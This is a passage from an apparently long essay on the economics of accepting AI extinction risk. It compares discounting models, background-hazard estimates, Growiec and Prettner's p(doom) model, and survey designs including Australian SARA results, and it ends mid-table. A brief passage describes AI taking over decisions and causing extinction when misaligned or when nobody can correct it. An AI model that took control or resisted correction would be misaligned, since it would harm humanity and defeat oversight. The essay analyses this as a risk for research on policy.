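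The same answers give an absurd result if AI halves the death rate. With births at 1% a year and deaths at 0.5%, the population would grow by 0.5% a year, offsetting the median expert's time preference. R would then be zero, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. The same survey answer and formula can therefore support a tolerance of either 3% or nearly 100%. The experts were thinking about public projects that barely change the size of the population, so their answers should not be treated as a view on doubling the human lifespan.

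This input to the model comes from asking people. Drupp and colleagues collected specialists' recommendations about how much the future should count, so a model that uses them partly reflects economists' ethical views.

### If humanity could go extinct anyway

Jones's world without AI has no existential risk. In reality, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone even without advanced AI. Each future year counts only if humanity survives to see it, so a constant annual chance of extinction can be added to the discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

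The economist Nicholas Stern used a hazard of 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about the same level. If AI has no effect on this hazard, the discount rate rises from 2% to 2.1% both with and without AI, and the tolerance for a singularity with γ = 2 rises only from 7.1% to 7.3%. If AI removed the hazard, the tolerance would be 11.7%.

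| Background hazard | Tolerance if R is otherwise 2% | Tolerance if R is otherwise 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% a year, unaffected by AI | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% a year, removed by AI | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.1% a year, doubled by AI | 2.9% | AI is never worth adopting |

Removing the hazard has the same effect in the formula as cutting the ordinary death rate by a tenth, which is why a patient planner gains so much from it. At R = 0.5%, the planner would accept nearly six times as much risk from an AI that removed the hazard as from one that made people rich but left the hazard unchanged.

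AI could raise or lower the background hazard. Growiec and Prettner note that it might design vaccines and enforce nuclear disarmament, but it might also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely. They think the background hazard is so small that removing it would not offset the risk from AI itself, because they expect badly designed AI to shorten humanity's expected lifespan to decades.

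Natural disasters contribute little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, and removing a risk of that size would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the tolerance. Human-made hazards are harder to estimate. Growiec and Prettner report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the corresponding figures were 5% and about 3 points. Spread over the rest of the century, the risks other than AI come to roughly 0.09% a year for Ord and 0.03% for Metaculus. At the Metaculus figure, an AI that removed these risks would raise the tolerance from 7.1% to about 8.6%.

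### Whether growth makes humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object more fundamentally to treating the world without AI as safe. They define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They begin by distinguishing two sources of danger. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and continues for as long as the technology exists. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new.

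Under state risk, stopping technological progress is fatal in the long run. If the world stays at a technology level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its total over all time to be finite.

Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and society passes through every level in turn. The risk at each level equals the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there, so faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening that time. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress can't make it more likely. Either way, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run has no reason to slow down.

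This argument depends on the hazard falling eventually, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might. In their model, technology raises both potential consumption and danger, and a planner can sacrifice some consumption for safety. While people are poor, another dollar of consumption matters a lot and the future isn't worth much, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people get richer, another dollar matters less and the future is worth more, until spending on safety becomes worthwhile and the hazard starts to fall. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

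In their simulation, the first year can be read as 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1% a year today, peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2%, and then declines slowly. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people would hold growth to 0.8% for the sake of safety. Humanity's chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%.

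A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise humanity's chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of danger. To someone who cares only about long-run survival, an AI that did nothing except bring the whole path of technology forward by ten years would be worth a one-time extinction risk of up to 1.1%. An AI that immediately ended all other existential risk would be worth a risk of up to 35%. Jones's formula gives a tolerance of zero to someone who doesn't discount the future and expects only wealth from AI. The results differ only because Jones's formula assumes that the world without AI is safe.

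The result also depends on γ, because in this model humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or lower, people keep valuing extra consumption so highly that they never cut the hazard fast enough. Some evidence on how the value of life varies with income implies a γ below 1. If that evidence is right, people will take large gambles for wealth and won't buy lasting safety when they get rich.

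The argument is weaker for AI specifically. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technology together, and note that it may be better to speed up vaccines and slow down tools for engineering pathogens. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace, and speeding up dangerous technology alone reduces the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. Fast progress in AI could resemble this example if AI safety research didn't keep up.

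The danger in Jones's gamble is also a transition risk, because it comes from adopting AI and happens once. If every new technology carries a fixed risk on arrival, faster progress only brings the risks forward, and halting progress would avoid them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of faster growth is ambiguous in this case, although safety policy widens the range of conditions under which faster growth helps. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they criticise models in which stagnation is "perfectly safe" and conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. The abstract implies that growth and safety conflict only above that rate, which a jump to 10% growth or a singularity may well exceed.

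A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* also objects that stagnation might be better than climbing over the peak if the hazard is low now and the peak ahead is high. Whether this is right depends on the discount rate. Someone who considers only the infinite future should always want to get past the peak, since any constant hazard is eventually fatal. At R = 2%, however, everything more than 200 years from now makes up about 2% of the discounted future, so a low constant hazard is nearly as good as none, and safe millennia afterwards can't justify a dangerous century. At R = 0.5%, the share is 37%, and the case for crossing the peak is much stronger.

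### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner calculate tolerances with a wide range of discount rates and get much lower figures than Jones. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their model, growth can explode only if AI also takes over the main decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit it. Consumption then grows at up to 30% a year, roughly as fast as computing power has grown, compared with 1.75% without a takeover.

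They break the probability of doom into four conditions. Transformative AI has to arrive and take over. It then causes extinction if its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (it is misaligned) or if its goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them (it isn't corrigible). If each condition has a probability of one-half, the chance of doom is 19%.

Their tolerance for immediate misalignment can be compared with Jones's δ*, because extinction happens straight away or not at all. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth, they find that the planner would accept a risk of only 0.28%. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the summary of results both give 0.28%. Jones's formula gives 15.8% for the same growth rates, discount rate and curvature, which is more than 50 times as high.

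The difference comes entirely from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at a subsistence minimum, and they don't fit the utility function to the VSL. Their results require consumption today to be about 47,000 times that minimum, as it would be if consumption were measured in dollars and the minimum were set at $1 a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes v about 430, so a year of life would be worth $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000.

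| γ | v implied by Growiec and Prettner's results | Their tolerance | Tolerance with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 in their model therefore also multiplies the value of life by more than 4,000. They say the low risk tolerances hold across a wide range of parameters, but they never vary the value of life separately. With a value of life consistent with people's behaviour, their model gives answers close to Jones's. The 0.28% figure shouldn't be treated as independent evidence that the acceptable risk is tiny.

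Their results also show that the effect of patience on risk tolerance depends on the utility function. At 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 88% under log utility, but reduces it from 0.28% to 0.08% at γ = 1.5. Jones's formula would predict this fall for any utility function with a ceiling. Their statement that a more patient population would accept a higher risk is therefore true of their log utility results but not of those at γ = 1.5.

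Unlike Jones, they also study extinction that comes later. With γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone on a known date if that date were at least 118 years away at a discount rate of 5%, 196 years at 3%, 613 years at 1% and 3,567 years at 0.2%. With v = 6, the figure at 3% would fall to about 63 years, so the planner would accept certain extinction within the lifetime of today's children in return for six decades of enormous wealth. A 3% discount rate gives everyone who would live after that date about 15% of the total weight, and many people would see this as a reason to reject the rate.

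If the danger grows with consumption and has no upper limit, the planner with γ = 1.5 never adopts AI. If the yearly hazard levels off, the planner accepts a level of at most about 0.009%. With v = 6, the highest acceptable level would be about 0.5%, so the planner would accept a risk that makes extinction likely within two centuries.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about safety spending holds up better. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely, and they use log utility because it gives the lowest amounts. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. At 30% growth, this sets consumption back by only about seven years. With v = 6 the share would still be 80%, because log utility doesn't give life the enormous value that it has at higher γ.

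Even when the risks of misalignment and of later failure are only 1% each, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption for most of the growth and discount rates they consider. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, so they conclude that society is underinvesting enormously. Their figures are the most that safety could be worth if money could buy it with certainty. The amount worth spending in practice is lower and depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, as in Jones's work on safety spending.

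## Asking people directly

Asking people what risk they would accept doesn't require a utility function or a discount rate, but the answers depend heavily on the question. "How safe should AI be?" and "What chance of extinction would you accept in return for 20 more years of life?" both concern acceptable risk, but only the second can yield a break-even probability.

A good question has to specify the bad outcome (extinction or something smaller), the benefits for survivors, and what happens if society says no. Surveys easily leave out the last of these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI developers now report marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Survey respondents likewise need to know the baseline. If a question gives a 2% risk of extinction with AI, it should make clear whether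 that figure includes the risk from nuclear war and pandemics or adds to it.

### Five kinds of question

The simplest format asks for a safety standard and mentions no benefits:

> Compared with commercial aviation, should advanced AI be less safe, equally safe or safer?

Respondents don't have to give up anything for safety in this question, so hardly anyone has a reason to choose "less safe". Someone who would accept a 30% risk of extinction for enormous wealth would still prefer to get the same wealth with only the risk of a scheduled flight. The answer is therefore compatible with any level of risk tolerance.

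A fixed gamble adds a benefit and a probability:

> Suppose advanced AI would make everyone ten times richer but carried a 1% chance of killing every human being. If society says no, life goes on much as it does now. Should society go ahead?

A respondent who accepts a 1% risk of extinction for a given benefit has a tolerance of at least 1% for that benefit, and one who refuses has a lower tolerance. On the web page *Should we build ASI*, visitors vote on a single gamble of this kind, with a 90% chance of a utopia without disease and a 10% chance of extinction. A visitor who votes no might accept a 9% risk, or no risk at all.

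Researchers can learn much more by asking randomly assigned groups about different probabilities. Suppose 70% accept a risk of 0.1%, 50% accept 1% and 20% accept 10%. The median tolerance is then 1%, and a fifth of people would tolerate 10% or more.

Another format trades time for safety:

> If society builds advanced AI now, there is a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. If society waits ten years, the chance falls to 0.5%. Should it wait?

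In terms of expected utility, a person should wait if

0.995 × U(wait) > 0.95 × U(now)

where U(now) and U(wait) are the values of the two futures if humanity survives. This holds as long as waiting costs less than about 4.5% of U(now). How much it costs depends on how much AI improves life and on the discount rate. Suppose AI makes every year better by the same amount, life without AI stays as it is, and the effective discount rate is 2%. The next ten years then make up 18% of the discounted future, so waiting loses 18% of the gain from AI. That is less than 4.5% of U(now) only if the whole gain is less than about 25% of U(now), and the gain as a share of U(now) is the break-even probability. A person who would wait therefore has a tolerance below about 25%.

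Researchers can also ask for the limit itself:

> Suppose advanced AI would make everyone ten times richer. What is the highest chance of human extinction at which you would still want society to go ahead?

The answer is the respondent's break-even probability for that benefit. Few people have thought about such a number, so a researcher may prefer to ask about specific probabilities one at a time. A respondent who accepts 1%, refuses 10% and then accepts 3% has a tolerance between 3% and 10%.

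The average of people's stated limits could mislead. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how likely Americans thought extinction from AI this century was. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Those were forecasts, but if people's limits vary as much, the mean would mostly reflect a minority with very high answers. The median, or better the whole distribution, would be more informative.

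A choice experiment reveals the most, because it varies the risk and the benefits together. Respondents see a table like this one and pick the future they would prefer:

| | Future A | Future B | No advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Income | Twice today's | Four times today's | As today |
| Extra years of life | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Each respondent answers perhaps ten versions with different entries. The researcher then looks for weights that explain the choices. In a simple version, each future gets a score:

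score = a × (doublings of income) + b × (extra years of life) − c × (percentage points of risk)

People are more likely to choose a future with a higher score. In the standard statistical model, each future's share of the choices is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the weights are a = 0.6, b = 0.05 and c = 0.4. Future A scores 0.45, Future B scores 0.6 and the world without AI scores 0. About 36% of people would choose A, just over 40% would choose B, and 23% would choose neither.

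Dividing one weight by another gives the trade-offs. With these invented weights, a doubling of income is worth 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk (0.6/0.4), and 20 extra years of life are worth 2.5 (1.0/0.4). The researcher can calculate the risk tolerance for any mixture of benefits, even one that no respondent saw, but the estimates become unreliable far outside the range of the questions.

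Respondents need the option of no advanced AI. Without it, their answers show which of two AI futures they prefer but not whether they want either, so the researcher can't calculate a break-even probability. The researcher can also add a separate weight for having advanced AI at all, to capture any dislike of the technology that doesn't depend on the stated risk.

### What Australians answered

The University of Queensland's 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) used three of these formats with 933 Australians. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, reported the results (Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*):

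- 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Delays of 50 years also had majority support.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the underlying technical report to 26 November 2025. Noetel's article describes the questions in his own words and omits the definition of catastrophe, the answer options and the weighting. These gaps matter most for the third result. If respondents could only say yes or no, half accepted the gamble and the median tolerance is about 1%. If a fifth answered "don't know", only 30% accepted it. The weighting matters because people who volunteer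 for a survey about AI may differ from the rest of the population. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports both the quotas and the population weighting for another Australian survey, of 2,010 people in January 2026. Even a perfectly random sample of 933 people would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Noetel's comparison with aviation suggests that the forecasts of catastrophe include events much smaller than extinction, though respondents may have had something else in mind. He puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year and the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, or 600,000 expected deaths a year and about 45 million by 2100. If he used his lowest forecast, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, an average catastrophe would kill about 2.25 billion people, a little over a quarter of humanity. If every catastrophe were an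 extinction, the same forecast would make AI nearly 15,000 times as dangerous as aviation.

This ambiguity affects the gamble result in only one direction. Anyone who refuses a 1% risk of losing a quarter of humanity should also refuse a 1% risk of losing everyone. So at least half the respondents would probably accept only an extinction risk below 1% for these benefits, if they meant what they said. Calibrated models imply that far higher risks are acceptable.

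The 80% support for a delay is harder to interpret. If "catastrophe" meant extinction, the earlier calculation implies that those respondents have tolerances below 25%. A smaller catastrophe would make waiting less worthwhile, so support would imply an even lower tolerance. If the 50-year question offered the same cut in risk, supporting it would imply a tolerance below about 7%, because the next 50 years make up 63% of the future at a discount rate of 2%. But these limits assume that respondents considered what they would lose by waiting. In Noetel's description, the question mentions no benefits from having AI sooner. Respondents who expect little from AI would also lose little by delaying it.

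The aviation result has no clear numerical meaning. If AI were allowed to cause no more expected deaths than aviation does (150 a year among 8.2 billion people), the maximum chance of extinction would be about 1 in 55 million a year. If instead each day of living with AI counted as one flight, at Noetel's figure of a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, the maximum would be about 1 in 80,000 a year. The second limit is over 600 times higher than the first, and probably few respondents had either in mind.

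The results also show that the safety standard people want is a poor guide to the risk they will accept. Since 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only half refused the gamble, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. On the stricter reading, the aviation standard would allow a risk of about 1 in 730,000 over the rest of the century, so people who accepted the gamble were willing to take a risk several thousand times higher in return for a benefit.

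One of the researchers behind the 2024 edition of SARA raised this problem in the comments on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, an online forum post. He wrote that he didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the trade-offs had been more salient, for example if respondents had seen what they would lose by prioritising safety. The 2025 questions about delay and the gamble partly test this. Other 2025 questions still leave out the amounts. For example, 72% wanted the government to prioritise managing risks over driving innovation, but this doesn't show how much innovation they would give up.

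### Surveys that ask something else

Studies that ask people for the highest probability of extinction they would accept seem to be rare. Most surveys on AI risk in 2025 and 2026 asked for forecasts, which don't show what risk the respondents would accept. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 how likely various harms were, and left the benefits for a later survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks by the probability and severity of harm. In the autumn of 2025, the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Two-thirds thought that advanced AI without proper safeguards had at least a 61% chance of causing "significant harm to humanity", according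 to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

Other surveys asked people to weigh benefits against risks without attaching numbers to either. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought the potential risks of AI to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% thought the opposite. This shift could mean that Australians now expect more harm, expect fewer benefits, or are less willing to take a risk for the same benefits.

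*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) links the risk people accept to the benefits and dangers they see. Participants read about a future in which generative AI helps settle legal conflicts. They rated the risks, the benefits and how acceptable the risk was, and explained their ratings. They rated the severity of the risks 3.0 out of 5, and a regression showed which factors were associated with greater acceptance. Such ratings can explain why people accept a risk, but they don't translate into probabilities.

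Researchers can also measure how much people care about extinction by asking about spending to prevent it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The studies found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society and think it deserves greatly increased resources. But people's willingness to spend on preventing a danger doesn't show what benefits would persuade them to accept it.

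### How experts would set a limit

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, asked experts how society should set limits for AI, but not what the limits should be. In the autumn of 2024 they invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside the network. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so an average near 1 means they somewhat agreed.

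Four of the statements concerned the basis for a risk threshold:

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Thresholds in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday activities, such as driving | −0.02 |

The experts gave three of these methods equally lukewarm support and were neutral about everyday risks. These ratings don't fit together well, because cost-benefit analysis normally uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate largely from everyday choices. An expert who supports cost-benefit analysis but rejects such evidence needs another source for the value of life, perhaps surveys. Participants also agreed (0.82) that other industries' thresholds might not apply to AI, which qualifies their support for using them.

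Asking the public what risk they would accept was not one of the four methods. The closest statement, that the public should provide input into thresholds, averaged 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions and even 1.12 for input from AI companies. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public for a forecast, but knowing how a model works doesn't help anyone decide what chance of death they would accept for a longer life.

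The experts mostly wanted a system like the one British nuclear regulators use, with one threshold for unacceptable risks (1.25), another for broadly acceptable ones (0.91) and a duty to keep reducing the risks in between (0.90). They also wanted different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). A break-even probability for extinction could inform only the threshold for unacceptable risks, and only for one kind of harm.

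Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deploying AI (average rating 1.22), but their average rating was exactly zero for a strict rule prohibiting deployment above the threshold. The main reason was that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below a limit (1.44). About a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical at all, the largest neutral share for any statement. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

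Participants strongly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that would include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's framework and recommended that the developer state, as a probability and a severity, the maximum risk it would accept.

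These averages are rough because only about 130 people rated the statements about the basis for thresholds, so differences as small as 0.63 versus 0.59 are not meaningful. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they were.

### How answers go wrong

People often react to the word "extinction" and ignore the probability attached to it. Few have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and both can seem like a small chance of something unthinkable. A researcher can detect this by showing one group a 0.1% risk, another 1% and another 10%, with the same benefits. If about the same share refuses in every group, the answers contain almost no information about how much risk people would tolerate. Separate groups work better than asking each person all three questions, because someone who sees all three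 will notice the number changing and try to be consistent.

We should also check whether people's answers change with the size of the benefit. People who would accept a 2% risk for twice their income should accept a higher risk for ten times their income. The 2013 repeat of the 1978 study by Fischhoff and his colleagues found no such relationship, so its participants may not have been weighing benefits. In SARA, support for a delay was apparently lower for 50 years than for 10, so respondents seem to have paid some attention to its length. Noetel reports only one version of the gamble, so we can't tell from his figures whether the 1% affected people's answers.

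The numbers on the questionnaire can also influence the answers, because unsure respondents look for a hint about what is reasonable. If a question starts at 10% and works downwards, respondents may settle on a higher limit than if it starts at 0.01% and works upwards. Researchers can test for this by choosing each respondent's starting number at random and comparing the results. Any large gap between the groups comes from the questionnaire, since the groups should otherwise have the same tolerances.

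Answer categories can have a similar effect. When an audience at a Harvard event chose from ranges of probability, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question with their own numbers gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the gap, including the ranges and the audience's choice to attend. The two groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the ranges contributed.

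Surrounding questions can influence people too. In 2023 the pollster YouGov asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. To avoid forcing respondents to accept that AI could end humanity, it asked its follow-up question only of those who did not think this impossible. A survey on acceptable risk has to ask respondents to assume the danger, but it can at least avoid printing expert forecasts next to the gamble. *Should we build ASI* prints estimates of 10–20% there.

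Some people refuse to accept any risk of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits. They may think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, or they may not believe AI would deliver the promised benefits. Others may not believe the stated risk. Someone who thinks the real chance of extinction is 15% may turn down a gamble described as having a 1% chance. People can also decline to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

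Someone who refuses to trade extinction risk for benefits will reject every gamble, however small the risk or large the benefit. Researchers can test for this by including a gamble with a 1-in-a-billion risk and asking anyone who still refuses to explain why. A person who writes that no benefit could justify any risk of extinction genuinely has zero tolerance. A person who writes that companies would keep all the profits has rejected the scenario, so their tolerance for the gamble as described remains unknown.

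How a researcher treats people who refuse every level of risk can change the result considerably. Suppose 30 out of 100 respondents do so. If the researcher counts their tolerance as zero, the median is the answer of the 50th person from the bottom. If the researcher leaves them out, the median is the answer of about the 65th, who may accept several times as much risk.

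## Comparing survey answers with model answers

A survey answer and a model's answer are comparable only if both concern the same gamble. Two of the Australian questions describe a gamble in enough detail to put to a model. Half the sample refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% supported a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. The aviation question doesn't include a benefit, so we can't infer from it how much risk people would accept in exchange for one.

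The calculations below assume the catastrophe kills everyone. If it killed only a quarter of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be a quarter as large, and the acceptable probability under the models would be about four times the stated one.

### Twenty more years of life

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI would make that 60. If they value every year equally, they should accept an existential risk δ as long as (1 − δ) × 60 is more than 40, which means a risk of up to 33%.

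The philosopher Nick Bostrom does the same kind of calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a much larger benefit. He supposes that AI-developed medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even probability is then 1 − 40/1400, or 97%. His general rule is

δ* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

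where m is the yearly risk of death, q is the quality of a year of life, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with AI. For the Australian question, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/60. If life with AI were also twice as good, the tolerance would be 67%.

Discounting lowers these figures because the extra years come last. At 3% a year, the next 40 years are worth 23.3 undiscounted years and the next 60 are worth 27.8, so the tolerance is 16%. It also depends on how long a person has left:

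| Years left without AI | Tolerance for 20 more years, undiscounted | Tolerance at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 56% |
| 20 | 50% | 35% |
| 40 | 33% | 16% |
| 60 | 25% | 8% |

The planner in Jones's model would accept less risk than the 40-year person, because life expectancy in that model is 100 years and 20 more is a smaller proportional gain. If AI raised life expectancy to 120 and left growth at 2%, the planner would tolerate a risk of 8.6% at γ = 2, 8.5% at γ = 3, and 9.5% under log utility. Raising v from 6 to 12 at γ = 2 would lower the tolerance to 8.5%. Solving climate change would justify additional risk. At γ = 2, a benefit worth about 15% of consumption every year would justify a 1% risk by itself.

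By all of these calculations, people should take the gamble that half the Australians refused. Changing γ or v doesn't resolve the disagreement, because these parameters govern how people trade money against life, and the gamble is mostly a trade of life against life.

A very high discount rate could explain the refusals. A person with 40 years left would have to discount the future at about 11% a year to have a limit of 1%. Another possible explanation is that extra years lose value as life gets longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although someone who valued all years equally would be indifferent. It therefore applies a CRRA function to years of life, with a curvature of 0.26, which it describes as typical of health economics. This lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 26%, or to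 12% with 3% discounting. Without discounting, a 1% limit requires a curvature of about 0.975, at which even a 1,400-year life would justify a risk of only 8%.

Respondents may also doubt the promised benefit. Someone who values all years equally would have a limit of 1% if they thought AI had only a 1-in-50 chance of delivering the extra 20 years. With 3% discounting, a 1-in-20 chance would give the same limit.

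The chance of the benefit can vary a lot even when the risk is similar, as the illustrative scenarios in Growiec and Prettner show. If each of their four conditions has a probability of one-half, there is a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance of the future they call cornucopia, in which AI takes over and remains friendly. In another scenario, the chance of doom is 15% and that of cornucopia is 65%. A survey question that gives only the risk leaves respondents to guess the chance of the benefit.

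### The ten-year delay

The delay question is a choice between adopting AI now at a 5% risk and adopting it in ten years at a 0.5% risk. With Jones's usual inputs (γ = 2, v = 6, R = 2%, 10% growth with AI and an unchanged death rate), adopting now is worth 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6. If society waits, the first ten years of ordinary life are worth 55.2. Society is richer by the time it adopts AI, so welfare from then on is 343.2. Discounting over ten years reduces this to 281.0, and the 0.5% risk reduces it to 279.6. Waiting is worth 55.2 + 279.6 = 334.8, which is more than adopting now, so the planner supports the delay.

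Other assumptions give different answers. Only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Assumptions | Adopt now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, death rate unchanged | 324.6 | 334.8 | Wait |
| γ = 2, life expectancy rises from 100 to 120 | 354.7 | 360.6 | Wait |
| γ = 2, death rate halved | 435.1 | 429.6 | Adopt now |
| Log utility, death rate unchanged | 522.5 | 511.5 | Adopt now |
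| Log utility, death rate halved | 802.2 | 754.0 | Adopt now |

In the first row, the planner would support a delay of any length, because the 5% risk is just above the 4.9% tolerance and never adopting AI would be better than adopting it now. In the second row, the planner would support a delay of up to about 17 years. With γ = 2, AI would have to cut the death rate by more than about 36% for the planner to refuse the ten-year delay.

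The Australians' support for a delay therefore fits a cautious calibration. In a model with γ = 2 and modest medical gains, the ten-year delay is worthwhile, and 80% of the sample supported it. But the 1% gamble is also worthwhile in that model, so the model matches only one of the two answers from respondents who supported the delay and refused the gamble.

The delay question is also ambiguous about who would die while society waits. A person who is certain to live 40 more years can expect 59.8 years if society waits and 57 if it doesn't. But if they face a 1-in-40 risk of death every year, they have a 22% chance of dying before AI arrives, and waiting gives them 55.3 years instead of 57. With the 1,400-year lifespan, the same person would want AI immediately. If safety improves at the pace in the survey question, a tenfold cut in risk over ten years, waiting would make sense for them only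 if the initial risk were above about 9.5%.

### Working backwards from an answer

The inference can also run from the survey to the model. Suppose that people would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction for unlimited consumption, a singularity that didn't lengthen their lives. With ordinary growth of 2%, the formula for that case is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1) × 2%/R)

and a researcher can solve for any one input while keeping the others at Jones's values:

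- With v = 6 and R = 2%, γ would have to be about 4.5. The value of life would then rise by about 4.7% for each 1% rise in consumption, when the published estimates range from 0.5% to 1.7%.
- With γ = 2 and R = 2%, v would have to be 49. A year of life would be worth almost $2 million and the VSL would be about $78 million.
- With γ = 2 and v = 6, R would have to be about 0.15%. Welfare 460 years from now would count half as much as welfare today.

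Each of these is hard to believe, but smaller changes to all three inputs give the same tolerance. With γ = 3, v = 9.5 and R = 1%, it is again 1%. One survey answer can't identify three parameters, so a 1% limit doesn't show that people have an extreme view about any of them.

Asking about more than one benefit helps. Suppose that consumption rises k-fold once and stays there, and that incomes would otherwise stay constant. R then drops out, and

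δ*/(1 − δ*) = G/v, where G = [1 − k^(1−γ)]/(γ−1)

The left side is the odds of extinction that a person would accept. If the person answers for both a doubling and a tenfold rise, dividing the tenfold odds by the doubling odds cancels v, so the ratio depends only on γ. It is 3.3 for log utility, 1.8 for γ = 2 and 1.3 for γ = 3. The researcher can infer γ from this ratio, then use γ and either answer to calculate v.

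The next table shows how people would answer under each of the three explanations for a 1% limit. Their answers would be the same under all three for a singularity, but would differ for smaller benefits.

| Explanation | Singularity, incomes otherwise growing 2% a year | Doubling, incomes otherwise constant | Tenfold rise, incomes otherwise constant |
|---|---|---|---|
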